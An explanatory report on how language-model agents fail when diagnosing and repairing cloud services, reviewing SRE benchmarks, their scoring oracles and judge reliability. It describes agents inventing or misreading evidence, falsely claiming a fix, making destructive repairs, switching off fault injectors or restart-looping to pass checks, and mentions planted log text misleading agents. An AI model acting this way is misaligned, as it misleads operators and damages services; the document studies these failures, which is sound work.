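# How language-model agents fail when they diagnose and repair cloud services

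## What does an agent do when a cloud service breaks?

Site reliability engineering, or SRE, is the work of keeping online services running. Much of it is finding out why something broke and fixing it. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have given parts of this work to language-model agents. An agent is a program in which a model such as Claude or GPT picks a command, reads its output and picks the next, until it has an explanation for the problem or, in some products, has repaired it. Amazon and Microsoft each sell one. These agents fail in a handful of recurring ways.

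### Services, faults and symptoms

Developers usually split a large cloud application into services, each of which does one job and calls the others over the network for everything else. For example, researchers use an imitation social media site called Social Network as a test bed. It has a front end that responds to the user's browser, a service that assembles new posts, a service called user-service that handles accounts and log-ins, and many others. Each service runs in one or more containers, which package a program with the files it needs.

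Kubernetes is the widely used software that starts these containers, places them on machines and restarts them when they fail. Engineers declare the state they want (say, three copies of user-service, reachable at a certain address), and Kubernetes keeps moving the actual state toward it. It also runs health checks, which *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes: a liveness probe finds a container that has stopped responding, so that Kubernetes can restart it, and a readiness probe takes an unhealthy one out of service. Kubernetes therefore fixes many small breakdowns itself, and engineers and agents mostly handle problems that a restart does not fix. These include cases in which the declared state is itself wrong, because Kubernetes will keep enforcing the bad setting.

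A *fault* is an underlying defect, such as a bug, a wrong setting or a bad disk. A *symptom* is a visible effect of the fault. When users notice that the service is down or degraded, engineers call it an *incident*. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 fault scenarios on live Kubernetes systems, builds on the same distinction, which comes from older work on dependable computing. The distinction matters because services depend on one another. If user-service stops answering, the front end starts returning errors and the alarm goes off there, even though the fault is elsewhere. According to *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, a January 2026 study from the University of Waterloo, this distance between symptom and cause is a large part of why cloud faults are hard to diagnose.

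Engineers work from *telemetry*, the data that a running system emits. Logs are timestamped messages that programs write, such as `02:14:07 ERROR front-end: connect to user-service failed: connection refused`. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as a front-end error rate that rises from 0.2% at 01:15 to 38% at 02:15. A trace records the path of one request through the services, such as `POST /login: front-end, 4 ms > user-service, connection refused`. (All three examples are invented.) In SREGym, the agent gets a separate tool for each kind of telemetry, plus `kubectl`, the command-line program for Kubernetes. The agent can use `kubectl` both to inspect the system and to change it, so it serves for investigation and repair.

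### From alert to cleanup

An incident usually begins with an alert. Monitoring software sends one when it detects a condition that someone has specified, such as an error rate that stays above 5% for five minutes.

One fault can set off alerts in every service that depends on the broken one, so the agent's next job is to group them. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) quotes the president of NeuBird AI, which sells an agent for this work, as saying that some customers were getting millions of alerts a day when they signed on. That is a vendor's figure from a conference interview, but the problem is real enough that Amazon Web Services (AWS) made grouping a separate stage of its agent's work. AWS's *Autonomous incident response* explains that the agent compares each new alert with investigations active in a recent window, typically 20 minutes, using factors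 such as timing, region and similarity of components. The agent then links the alert to an existing investigation or opens a new one, and a person can undo a wrong link.

*Diagnosis* is finding the fault behind the symptoms. Engineers call it root cause analysis, or RCA. *Remediation* is changing the system to end the incident, and many papers call it mitigation. Remediation can end an incident without fixing the fault. In a worked example in Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, an alert reports high memory use, the agent proposes a restart, a person approves it, and memory use falls from 94% to 42%, which ends the incident. But in justifying the restart, the agent notes that a restart had resolved a similar problem in January, which suggests that the underlying fault was never fixed.

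After the remediation, the engineer or agent checks whether users' requests succeed again. The last step is cleanup, which means removing anything the investigation left behind, such as test containers or temporary permissions. Microsoft's sequence for its own agent includes diagnosis, choosing an action, checking permissions, executing or proposing the action, and verifying that it worked, but not cleanup.

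Agents don't always follow these steps in order. When a repair changes nothing, a sensible agent takes that as evidence and returns to diagnosis. Clark and colleagues saw this in the number of repairs attempted by Stratus, an agent built for SRE work, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 1.88 attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.82 after a wrong one.

### The agent's loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that carries out its requests. Most use a pattern called ReAct, from a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes ReAct as a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. The model receives the alert, its instructions and a list of tools. It writes a line or two of reasoning and names a tool to call. The program runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model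 continues from the longer text.

Everything the model knows about this particular incident is in that growing text, which mixes tool output with the model's own earlier remarks. A guess from the fourth step is still there at the twelfth, a few lines away from real log messages. A result that contradicts the guess can lead the model to try something different at the next step, but nothing in the loop forces it to.

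When a cloud service breaks, agents mostly inspect it. Clark and colleagues classified the tool calls of Stratus and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The models were Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, all of which now have successors. Between 60 and 72% of the calls were `kubectl` commands that only read, and two commands, one for the state of components and one for container logs, made up about 87% of these reads. The agents made about 19 to 28 reads before their first change. Claude Code and Codex used monitoring tools for only 2–3% of their calls, while Stratus, which has purpose-built tools for metrics and traces, used those for 15–17%. To make repairs, Stratus tended to edit a setting in place, while the two coding agents tended to restart a service, which does not fix a bad setting.

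A single loop works poorly when there is far more telemetry than a model can take in. One solution is to split the work between two agents. A *controller* decides what to look for and writes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "list the services whose error rate rose after 02:10". An *executor* turns the instruction into code, runs it on the data and returns the result, which the controller uses to write its next instruction. *RCAgent* (2023) is an early example of a similar design, in which a controller agent coordinates the investigation and calls on "expert agents" for specialised jobs. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, examined 1,675 runs of the controller and executor design on OpenRCA, a public collection of recorded incidents. The split keeps the controller's text short, but the controller then reasons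 from what the executor returns. If the code does something slightly different from what the controller asked for, the controller may have no way to notice.

### One fault, start to finish

SREGym includes a problem in which user-service has a wrong network port. A port is a number that directs an incoming message to the right program on a machine. Kubernetes puts a fixed address in front of each service's containers, accepts calls there and forwards them to the port on which the program listens. Suppose that the program in user-service listens on port 9090, and that at 02:11 somebody's configuration change sets the forwarding to port 9999, where nothing listens. (The numbers and times are invented, here and below.)

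Users can no longer log in. The front end's log fills with "connection refused" errors, its error rate climbs, and every failed trace ends at the call to user-service. Yet the user-service containers appear healthy. They are running, have not restarted, use little CPU, and have no errors in their logs. The logs also contain no requests after 02:11, but missing entries are easy to overlook. Kubernetes does not intervene because the health checks go straight to the containers and pass, and the actual state matches the declared one. To find the fault, the agent has to compare the forwarding port in the configuration (9999) with the port the program logged at startup (9090).

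At 02:15 an alert reports errors at the front end, and a minute later another reports that new posts are failing. Both paths run through user-service, so the alerts belong together. At about the same time, a container of the search service crashes and restarts by itself. This crash is *noise*, a harmless, temporary disturbance alongside the real fault, and the agent should leave it alone. The agent follows a trace to user-service, finds the containers healthy, checks how calls reach them and finds the port mismatch. The right repair is a single edit that sets the forwarding port back to 9090, with no restart. To check recovery, the agent tries to log in and watches the error rate return to its usual level. Checking only the corrected setting would not be enough, because a second fault could still be keeping users out.

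To clean up, the agent deletes the test container it started to try the connection. In the SREGym runs, about a fifth of the changes Codex made were launches of temporary containers for network tests. If the company deploys from configuration files in a repository, the agent also needs to correct the port there, a step that is easy to miss. Otherwise, the next deployment will bring the wrong port back.

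Each of the recurring failures could occur in this example. *Invented evidence* is a log line, metric value or tool result that the agent cites but that was never in its data. For instance, the agent might blame the outage on an "out of memory" message in the user-service log when the log contains no such message. *Misread evidence* is real data that the agent interprets in a way the data does not support. Here the agent might take "connection refused" as proof that user-service has crashed, although the containers are running and only the forwarding is wrong. In an *early stop*, the agent sees errors at the front end, names the front end as the cause and ends the investigation without opening the configuration of user-service.

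The other three concern the repair. An *omission* is a required step the agent never carries out, such as correcting the file in the repository. A *false completion claim* is a report that the work is done when the system's state shows that it isn't. For example, the agent restarts user-service, writes "service restored" and closes the incident while log-ins still fail. A *harmful remediation* damages something that worked, destroys data or evidence, or makes the incident worse. For example, the agent deletes and reinstalls the whole application to get a clean configuration, which erases the stored accounts.

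One failure often causes the next. An agent that misreads the refused connections as a crash is likely to restart the service, and if the restart runs without an error message, the agent can easily mistake it for a fix. Which failure an observer records then depends partly on which step the observer examines, and on the *oracle*, the procedure a benchmark uses to decide whether a diagnosis or remediation was right.

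### Who uses such agents at the end of 2026

AWS sells an agent now called AWS Ops Agent, though many sources call it AWS DevOps Agent. AWS names United Airlines, T-Mobile and Western Governors University among the agent's customers. T-Mobile describes its use as a pilot. At Western Governors University, an investigation took 28 minutes with the agent, compared with an estimated two hours without it.

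Until 25 August 2026, AWS's agent could investigate faults and recommend fixes but could not change anything itself. On that date, according to AWS's *What's new* list of changes, it gained the ability to create or modify resources. The feature is off by default. A customer who switches it on must still approve each change before it runs, and the agent refuses to delete resources even with approval. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature that same week on two faults from a demonstration kit. In the first, a firewall rule in front of a database was missing. The agent planned to restore the rule but could not, because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second, a network route was missing. Takayama approved the change, the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

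Microsoft's counterpart, Azure SRE Agent, can do more without a person's approval. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent proposes an action and waits, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts at once and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, and new agents start in that mode. But customers also set a mode for each incident response plan, the instructions for handling incoming incidents, and there the default is Autonomous. A new agent has read-only access, so it can't change anything until someone grants it permission. After that, if the customer leaves the plan's default in place, the agent can make repairs in production unsupervised. Even Review mode requires approval only for actions on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send e-mails and chat messages without asking.

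Many teams may not need a specialised product. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026), from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, points out that coding agents engineers already use, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, can investigate a Kubernetes cluster as they are. In SREGym, Claude Code did better than the specialised agent Stratus when both used Sonnet 4.6 without added noise. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the remediation right in 60.7% of runs, compared with 54.8% for Stratus. How much such an agent may do unsupervised depends on its approval settings and credentials. If it runs with the engineer's credentials, it can reach whatever the engineer can.

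Some large operators have also built agents for their own use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a literature survey, found four agent systems with reports of production use. One of them, KRCA, cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months. Another, DualLane, had a 7.1% rate of agent-caused errors after more than a year in service. All these reports come from the operators that built the agents, and nobody outside has repeated the measurements.

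## How can one tell that an agent has failed?

To tell whether an agent has failed, one has to know what was wrong with the service and whether it recovered. After a real outage, engineers usually have to reconstruct the cause, and their reports may leave part of it out, as Tran, Ha and colleagues point out in *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a collection of 950 public incident reports from Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Atlassian. Researchers who test agents therefore prefer incidents whose fault they know, often because they caused it. They then write an oracle, which compares the agent's work with what they know about the incident. Some well-known oracles have themselves been wrong.

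### Recorded incidents and live systems

One approach is to save the telemetry of an incident and give the agent the files. OpenRCA, the collection that Kim and colleagues used, holds 335 incidents from three services, labelled Telecom, Bank and Market, in 68.5 gigabytes of data with more than 523 million lines. Every agent gets the same data, so anyone can repeat the test. But the agent can't send a test request or change a setting, so the test can show that it invented evidence, misread evidence or stopped early, but not how it fails at repairs. Clark and colleagues argue that using saved data reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs.

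The other approach is to run a real application with simulated users, break it and let the agent work on it. Two earlier benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab by Chen and colleagues and ITBench by Jha and colleagues, do this. AIOpsLab splits each incident into four tasks (detecting the problem, locating it, explaining it and repairing it) and scores them separately. Clark and colleagues object that in real work, what an agent learns at one stage shapes the next. They drew 34 of SREGym's 90 scenarios from these two benchmarks and found most of the 34 rather simple, with a single fault in the application and no noise.

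A drawback of live systems is that no two runs are quite alike. To deal with this, *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) fixes the schedule of faults in advance, records each run and computes the score from the recording.

Much of the evidence in the following sections comes from five studies. Three are by Kim and colleagues, Clark and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues. The other two are the University of Waterloo study *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* and *InfraBench*, a benchmark of infrastructure work by Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026).

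| Study | What the agent works on | Models | Size | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Recorded telemetry (OpenRCA) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS 120B, Solar Pro 2, Claude Sonnet 4 | 335 incidents, 1,675 runs | Answer key for the diagnosis; Claude Opus 4.5, with human checks, for the kind of error |
| *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* | Alerts from recorded telemetry, plus a map of the system | Llama 3.2 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B and 32B), Llama 3.3 (70B), a distilled DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Command R+ (104B) | 300 faults, 48,000 runs | Answer key for the diagnosis; GPT-5 for reasoning failures in 3,073 runs |
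| Clark and colleagues (SREGym) | Live Kubernetes system, one scenario at a time | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 | 90 scenarios, 2,160 runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a checklist for the diagnosis; a program for the repair |
| Tian and colleagues (SRE-Marathon) | Live Kubernetes system, overlapping faults | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | Ten methods, three applications, about 60 faults per run | A program that reads the recording |
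| Gao and colleagues (InfraBench) | Live containers, virtual machines and physical machines | 18 pairs of agent and model, including Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3 | 12 tasks, 648 scheduled attempts | A program for the result; a model for risky commands |

The Waterloo study used models that a company could run on its own machines, and the smallest would fit on a laptop. Because of these sizes, given in billions of parameters (B), its results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

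### Wrong answers and bad reasoning in recorded incidents

Kim and colleagues count a diagnosis as perfect only if the agent names the right component, time and reason. In the invented example from the previous section, a configuration change at 02:11 sends user-service's traffic to a port where nothing listens. An agent that blames a crash of user-service at 02:11 has the right component and time but the wrong reason, so its diagnosis counts as partial.

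This measure shows that an agent was wrong but not why. To find out, Kim and colleagues had Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, read the record of each run and describe in its own words whatever had gone wrong. The researchers merged these descriptions into 12 kinds of error and wrote a yes/no question for each, such as "Did the agent rely on only one telemetry source?" The model then reread the records to answer those questions, and the researchers checked every classification.

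The resulting percentages add up to more than 100% because a run can contain several errors. The three errors in communication between controller and executor also have a different base from the others. Kim and colleagues give 405 mismatches between instruction and code as 18.8%, which implies a total of about 2,150 rather than 1,675, so one can't rank those three errors directly against the rest.

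In the OpenRCA runs, an agent could also fail because its code crashed or because the controller misunderstood the executor. The Waterloo researchers removed these complications to study the reasoning alone. They turned the telemetry into alerts beforehand, for example by flagging a metric whenever it moved more than three standard deviations from its mean. The model could not write code. It received the alerts and had tools for looking up entries and paths on a map of the system's services, their dependencies and the machines that host them.

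Most models worked in three ways: answering at once from the whole map, following the ReAct loop, and writing a plan and then carrying it out. The DeepSeek model could not call tools, so it only answered at once. Each model produced a ranked list of explanations, and an explanation was correct if it matched both the location and the type of the fault. Blind guessing would put the correct explanation in the top three in 6% of cases on the smaller of the two test systems and in 0.4% on the larger.

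The researchers in the Waterloo study developed a list of 16 types of reasoning failure from 170 outputs. They revised the definitions over seven rounds in which a person and a model labelled the same cases. GPT-5 then read 3,073 runs and classified them using the finished list. The rates of reasoning failure are based on those runs, while the accuracy figures are based on far more.

Of the 300 faults in the Waterloo study, 148 are OpenRCA's Market incidents, which Kim and colleagues also used. A failure found in both studies is therefore less strongly confirmed than it would be if they had used separate sets of incidents.

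### Nine questions about a diagnosis

An agent in SREGym first submits a diagnosis in ordinary language and later signals that it has finished the repair. It has 30 minutes, and nobody tells it whether the diagnosis was right. Each pair of agent and model tried every scenario three times without noise and three times with it. The noise consisted of two random disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes.

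A program scores the repair. It checks that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy again, using both the success rate of users' requests and the state of the cluster. The diagnosis is free text, so Clark and colleagues give it to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, together with the true cause and nine yes/no questions. Three ask about location (did the agent name the component where the fault began, rather than one that suffered from it?). Three ask about the nature of the fault, including concrete details such as the wrong port number. The last three ask about scope, meaning whether the agent listed the affected components and left out the others. The score for each group is its share of yes answers, and the total is the average:

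S = (location + nature + scope) / 3

The diagnosis passes if S is at least 7/9. Clark and colleagues chose this threshold so that no diagnosis can pass with one group entirely wrong, since a zero in any group limits S to 2/3, or 6/9. Suppose an agent reports that user-service has crashed and that log-ins therefore fail at the front end. The agent has the component and the consequences right, but it gives the wrong mechanism and type of fault and omits the port number. The score is (3/3 + 0/3 + 3/3) / 3 = 2/3, so the diagnosis fails.

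The threshold is more forgiving of vagueness. An agent that correctly blames the port but omits the number gets 8/9. An agent could even pass without saying what the fault is, by reporting only that something is wrong with user-service and describing the consequences correctly. It would miss the mechanism and the details, but a judge who takes the questions literally would still give it a yes for not naming a false type of fault. Its score would then be (3/3 + 1/3 + 3/3) / 3 = 7/9, which is high enough to pass.

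Clark and colleagues also report end-to-end success, which requires a correct diagnosis and a correct repair in the same run. This matters because an agent can repair a system after a wrong diagnosis, by luck or by trying something else.

### Sixty faults in an hour

Most benchmarks alert the agent to an incident and end when it answers. SRE-Marathon is more like a difficult on-call shift. For a nominal hour, a program injects about sixty faults into one application at a rate that rises fourfold, and then adds no new faults for half an hour. On average about six faults are active at once, with peaks of ten or eleven. Some are code changes that look sensible and pass the service's tests, while others are wrong settings or direct disturbances such as a slow network connection. The program removes each fault after four to twelve minutes.

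The agent gets no incident descriptions. Every two minutes it starts again with the alert history and its own saved notes, and it has 110 seconds to investigate and act. Tian and colleagues chose this pace to strain agents and do not claim it represents a typical hour in production.

For each fault, the agent can earn credit in three steps:

- **Correlation:** it has reported an incident that contains at least one alert the fault could have caused.
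- **Localization:** it has named exactly the faulty service and the thing in it that is responsible, such as a piece of code or a setting.
- **Repair:** it has acted on an affected service while the fault was active, and the system then recovered and stayed healthy.

With *a*, *b* and *c* standing for these steps (1 if achieved, 0 if not), the score for a run is

Score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × the average over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

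Here *d* is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, localization counts only after correlation, and repair counts only after both.

For example, a run might have three faults. The agent groups the alerts for a wrong port, names the cause and fixes it, which earns 1. It also recognises and locates a bug in a code change but repairs it too late, which earns 2/3. A third service hangs, and the agent restarts it successfully but never reports its alerts, so *a* is 0 and this earns nothing. The average is (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 = 5/9, so the score is 55.6. If the agent also tries to read a protected password, the score drops to 27.8, even if the system blocks the attempt. The other forbidden operations are deleting the part of the cluster that holds the benchmark and editing the benchmark's rules. In the main runs no agent attempted a forbidden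 operation, so the penalty never applied.

This score has the great advantage of not relying on a model to judge the agent. But the total should be reported with its component scores, because an agent that correlated every fault and never located or repaired one would get 33.3. Correlation credit is somewhat generous, since between 39 and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could belong to more than one active fault. Repair credit is strict because a correct repair that arrives late counts the same as no repair, and a fault that lasts four minutes leaves the agent only about two turns.

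### What the agent leaves behind

InfraBench, by Gao and colleagues, also checks the state of the system after service returns. Its 12 tasks include removing a dead machine from a database cluster, rebuilding a damaged disk array and correcting a job scheduler's settings. The agent has full administrator rights and usually 30 minutes per task. None of the tasks uses Kubernetes managed by a cloud provider, so InfraBench provides evidence about related tasks rather than about the systems SREGym uses.

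Each task has between 4 and 26 checks, which the researchers sort into three categories. Functional checks test whether the system works now, durability checks test whether the repair survives a restart or reapplying the configuration, and cleanup checks test whether the agent left anything behind. In the port example, a functional check would confirm that a user can log in, a durability check would confirm that the port is still correct after the next deployment, and a cleanup check would confirm that the agent's test container is gone. The categories cover different sets of tasks, and all the cleanup checks come from two tasks.

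For ten of the tasks, an attempt's score is the weighted share of checks it passes; the other two tasks give only pass or fail. The weight of a check is 1 − *p* + 0.1, where *p* is the share of all attempts that passed it. A check that 95% of attempts pass therefore weighs 0.15, and one that 10% pass weighs 1.0, so missing the hard one lowers the score more than missing six of the easy ones. In an example from Gao and colleagues, an attempt that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest scores about 0.53, where equal weights would give 0.875.

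These weights depend on which agents took part, so the average scores are hard to interpret on their own. The share of attempts that pass every check is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the weights.

The final checks can miss damage an agent did earlier in an attempt, so Gao and colleagues also had a language model search the agents' commands for seven kinds of danger, such as destructive disk operations. Logs exist for only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, including just one of the 36 by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers caution that an agent may have behaved unsafely even if there was no warning.

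### Oracles that hide failure

An oracle that only checks whether an alert has cleared can count a failed repair as a success. Clark and colleagues, citing the paper that introduced Stratus, report that a script that keeps restarting containers can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench without investigating anything. The restarts clear the alert but leave the defect in place, as the restart for high memory use in Microsoft's example probably did. A success rate of 44% on those problems is therefore no evidence that an agent can diagnose faults. An agent that cleared the alert this way and falsely claimed to have fixed the defect would be counted as successful. For this reason, SREGym's oracles query the running system and ignore the alerts.

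The way researchers break a system also matters. Some tools produce a symptom, for instance by dropping network packets, without creating any defect, so the only way to end the incident is to stop the tool. Clark and colleagues report that 6 of ITBench's 36 scenarios work this way, and that in both ITBench and AIOpsLab an agent can find the fault injector and switch it off. SREGym hides its injector from agents.

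SRE-Marathon also hides its fault injector, but its catalogue includes faults that make a service slow or unreachable from outside. It is unclear whether agents had the tools to end all of these faults. If they did not, the benchmark's design accounts for part of the shortage of repairs.

Diagnoses pose a different problem because the same cause can be described in many ways. Studies of incident reports commonly measure how closely the model's text resembles the engineers' text. Suppose the reference is "Log-ins failed due to a wrong port on user-service." The wrong answer "Log-ins failed due to a crash of user-service" shares six of its eight words with the reference, while the correct answer "Traffic goes to 9999, where nothing listens" shares only one of its seven.

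Tran and colleagues found that a wrong diagnosis can score highly in practice. In July 2022, a configuration change in a load balancer, a component that distributes traffic, prevented Google customers from attaching files to support requests. The cause suggested by a model was a fault in the "backend service, API, or database" behind file uploads. Tran and colleagues explain the high score by the way engineers tend to write root causes, which is in the form "A due to B", where A is the consequence and B the cause. A usually appears in the summary that the model receives, so an answer that repeats A can get most of the credit even if B is a guess.

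Measures that compare meaning instead of words can still give wrong diagnoses high scores. In CloudIR-Bench, all eight models scored between 77 and 82 out of 100 for root causes at every provider on one such measure, BERTScore. But people judged 99 of 375 root-cause predictions from three of the best models correct, about 26%. These were single models reading short summaries without tools, so the 26% does not apply to agents, though the weakness of the scoring method does.

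Low scores on benchmarks that require an exact label may understate what the agents found. Clark and colleagues report that agents often give a correct diagnosis but lose the point because their wording differs from the label.

### How reliable is a model as judge?

A model can recognise that two differently worded diagnoses mean the same thing, which is why researchers use models as judges. To test a judge, they compare its verdicts with a person's. The plain rate of agreement can mislead, though. Suppose a person and a model each mark 10% of runs as containing invented evidence, and both choose those runs at random. They will still agree on 82% of runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

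κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 in the example above and 1 when two judges always agree. In SREGym, an expert labelled 100 diagnoses, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the expert on 95% of them. The reported κ of 0.90 implies a chance agreement of 50%, since (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90. This is very good agreement, although it was measured against one expert's labels.

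Clark and colleagues then had two other models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, judge the same diagnoses. The two agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.94) and less well with the expert (κ = 0.70 and 0.76, respectively). The researchers conclude that the checklist matters more than the model that fills it in. But the two models evidently agreed partly because they made some of the same mistakes. The choice of judge still matters, since GPT-5.4 differed from the expert on 15% of the diagnoses, three times as often as Sonnet 4.6 did.

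Tran and colleagues chose not to use a model as judge in CloudIR-Bench for three reasons. Models tend to favour their own answers, they may lack the specialised knowledge, and their verdicts vary with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next. SREGym addresses the second objection fairly well by giving its judge the true cause, so that the judge only has to compare the agent's diagnosis with it. The first objection is harder to dismiss because the judge, Sonnet 4.6, also powers Claude Code and one version of Stratus in the same benchmark. A slight leniency toward these agents could go unnoticed even if the overall κ were high. Comparisons of one agent with and without noise are fairly safe from this bias, but small differences in diagnosis scores between Claude Code and Codex call for more caution. The bias does not affect the repair scores, which a program assigns.

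The Waterloo researchers avoided the problem by using GPT-5, which was not among the models they tested, as the judge. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled runs. They report agreement of κ = 0.92 but do not make clear whether this is between the two reviewers or between them and GPT-5. Thirty runs are also few for 16 kinds of failure, since a rare kind may appear in only one or two of them.

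Judging an agent's reasoning is also harder than comparing its diagnosis with a known cause. GPT-5 in the Waterloo study and Opus 4.5 in Kim and colleagues' study had to decide whether a step in a long record was unjustified, with no established correct answer for comparison. Kim and colleagues checked every classification, which helps catch mistakes. But a person who sees the model's classification first may be inclined to accept it, so this check is weaker than having someone label the runs independently.

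Judges are least reliable on rare failures. If 20 of 1,000 runs contain a certain error, a judge that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 will flag 67 runs, and 49 of those will be false alarms. If 700 runs contain the error, the same judge, at the same rates, will flag 645 runs, and only 15 will be false alarms.

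## Why do agents misread logs or cite evidence that does not exist?

Researchers often use "hallucination" both for misreading a real log and for citing one that never existed, but the two failures need different checks. An engineer can catch an invented log line by searching for it, but a misread line is in the log exactly as the agent quoted it, so the engineer also has to judge what it means. Agents also go wrong when they treat a guess about what a tool would return as an actual result, and when a controller relies on a summary of code that didn't do what the controller asked for.

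### Real data, false meaning

Cornacchia, Alabdulaal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Promise and Pain*, recorded a clear case of misreading on Social Network, the imitation social media site. They had not injected any fault. A database had started slightly later than user-timeline-service, which depends on it, so the service logged a series of connection errors and kept retrying. About twenty seconds later it logged that it was starting its server, which showed that the problem was over.

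The agent treated the errors as a current fault. It found the database running, the address and port correct, and no network rules in the way. It then found a log entry about a slow query, switched to suspecting poor performance, and added an unnecessary index to the database. In another run, the agent blamed the errors on the part of Kubernetes that translates service names into addresses. It tried several times to change that component's configuration and eventually ran out of steps. The agent recognised that the system was healthy in only one run with this late start. On average, the agents read about five times as much text per step in these runs as in runs with a real fault.

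The agents ran on GPT-4o and o1, which are old models by now, so these runs show how the mistake happens but little about how often current agents make it. The meaning of an error message depends on when the program wrote it and what the program logged afterwards, and the agent considered neither.

Kim and colleagues found that agents misread data in 71.2% of their 1,675 OpenRCA runs. The rate was high for every model, from 66.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 79.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. A run counted if the agent misinterpreted what the data means even once, and runs averaged 11 steps. Kim and colleagues call this error "hallucination in interpretation", but 71.2% is not the rate at which agents invent logs, which none of the study's 12 kinds of error counted separately. They also don't compare the rate of misreading in correct and incorrect diagnoses, so the figure doesn't show how many wrong answers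 misreading caused.

Agents misread evidence in several ways, such as mistaking the direction of a metric. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, the Waterloo study, includes the instructions for its judge, GPT-5, which illustrate most failures with an example. In one, a model sees that a container's memory metric is "down" and concludes that memory use is high. In this study, "down" meant that a value had fallen far below its usual level, so memory use was low. The everyday use of "down" to mean "broken" may contribute to such mistakes. The list of possible answers may also contribute, because high memory usage was one of only five fault types on the smaller test system.

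In another example, the model blames a database's background save for memory and disk problems, but the save started at 12:20 and the problems began at 12:15. The two timestamps are enough to rule out the save as the cause.

In Kim and colleagues' study, agents often looked at logs from the wrong period. They made timestamp errors in 23.3% of runs, mainly because they mixed up time zones. Suppose the alert in the port example gives local time and the logs use a time zone eight hours behind. An agent that searches the logs for 02:11 without converting the time will quote real messages, but they will come from a different part of the day and have nothing to do with the incident.

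Riddell (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, the thesis behind the Waterloo study, gives the share of runs in which GPT-5 found each failure:

| Failure | Answering at once | ReAct loop | Planning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing evidence that is not in the data | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Misreading a metric | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Placing a cause after its effect | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Treating an assumed tool result as real | 0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |

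The rates for metrics and time order are probably too low. The judge was instructed to stop checking an explanation for these errors once it found invented evidence, so a misread metric in the same explanation would not count. The columns are also hard to compare because the DeepSeek model appears only in the first one, and many runs by the two smallest models crashed when they had to plan first. A run that crashes before answering has fewer chances to show these failures.

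Kim and colleagues argue that the misreading comes mainly from the agent design their five models shared, because all five misread data at similar rates. The Waterloo results count against this, because those models misread metrics in about 30% of runs even though they worked alone, wrote no code and received ready-made alerts. The five models could also share a weakness because developers train them in similar ways. Kim and colleagues also link the misreading to a general tendency of language models to produce a coherent story, which would affect any design.

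Text that an attacker plants in a log can also mislead an agent, as Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, found.

### Evidence that was never there

The Waterloo judge's instructions give an example of invented evidence in which a model cites a rise in disk activity on a database at 12:05 on 1 September 2025, although the list of alerts has no such entry. The invented alert names a component, a time and a direction, as a real one would. A language model generates a plausible continuation of the text so far, and a plausible account of a database problem includes disk activity whether or not anyone measured it.

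Riddell reports invented evidence in 44 to 52% of runs, depending on how the model worked. The model had to give three explanations in each run, and a run counted if at least one of them cited invented evidence. For models that answered at once, the share of explanations with invented evidence could therefore be as low as 17%, if each affected run had only one, or as high as 52%, if all three had it in every affected run. Requiring three explanations probably raised the rate, since the researchers noticed that models often stretched to find a second or third.

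Lack of access can't explain the invented evidence in the first column, because those models had every alert and the whole system map. Mistakes by the judge, GPT-5, could account for some of it. GPT-5 was told to search the alerts up to three times for each piece of evidence and to call the evidence invented if it found no match, so if it overlooked the matching alert, it would count real evidence as invented.

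Every explanation had to include the path by which the fault spread from one component to the next. A program checked whether that path existed on the system map, which is a more objective test because it involves no model's judgement. The test is also strict, since a path that skips one component fails. On the smaller system, Qwen 3 (32B), answering at once, ranked the correct fault first in 31% of runs, more often than any other model. But its first explanation had a valid path in only 15% of runs, so at least half of the first explanations that named the right fault gave a path that did not exist.

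Models can invent evidence when they don't look for it, as the smaller Qwen 3 (4B) shows. In the ReAct loop, it had to use tools to explore the map, but it did so in only 23.4% of runs, compared with about 95% for most other models. Its first explanation had a valid path in 1% of runs. When the researchers gave it the whole map as text, this rose to only 13% on the smaller system.

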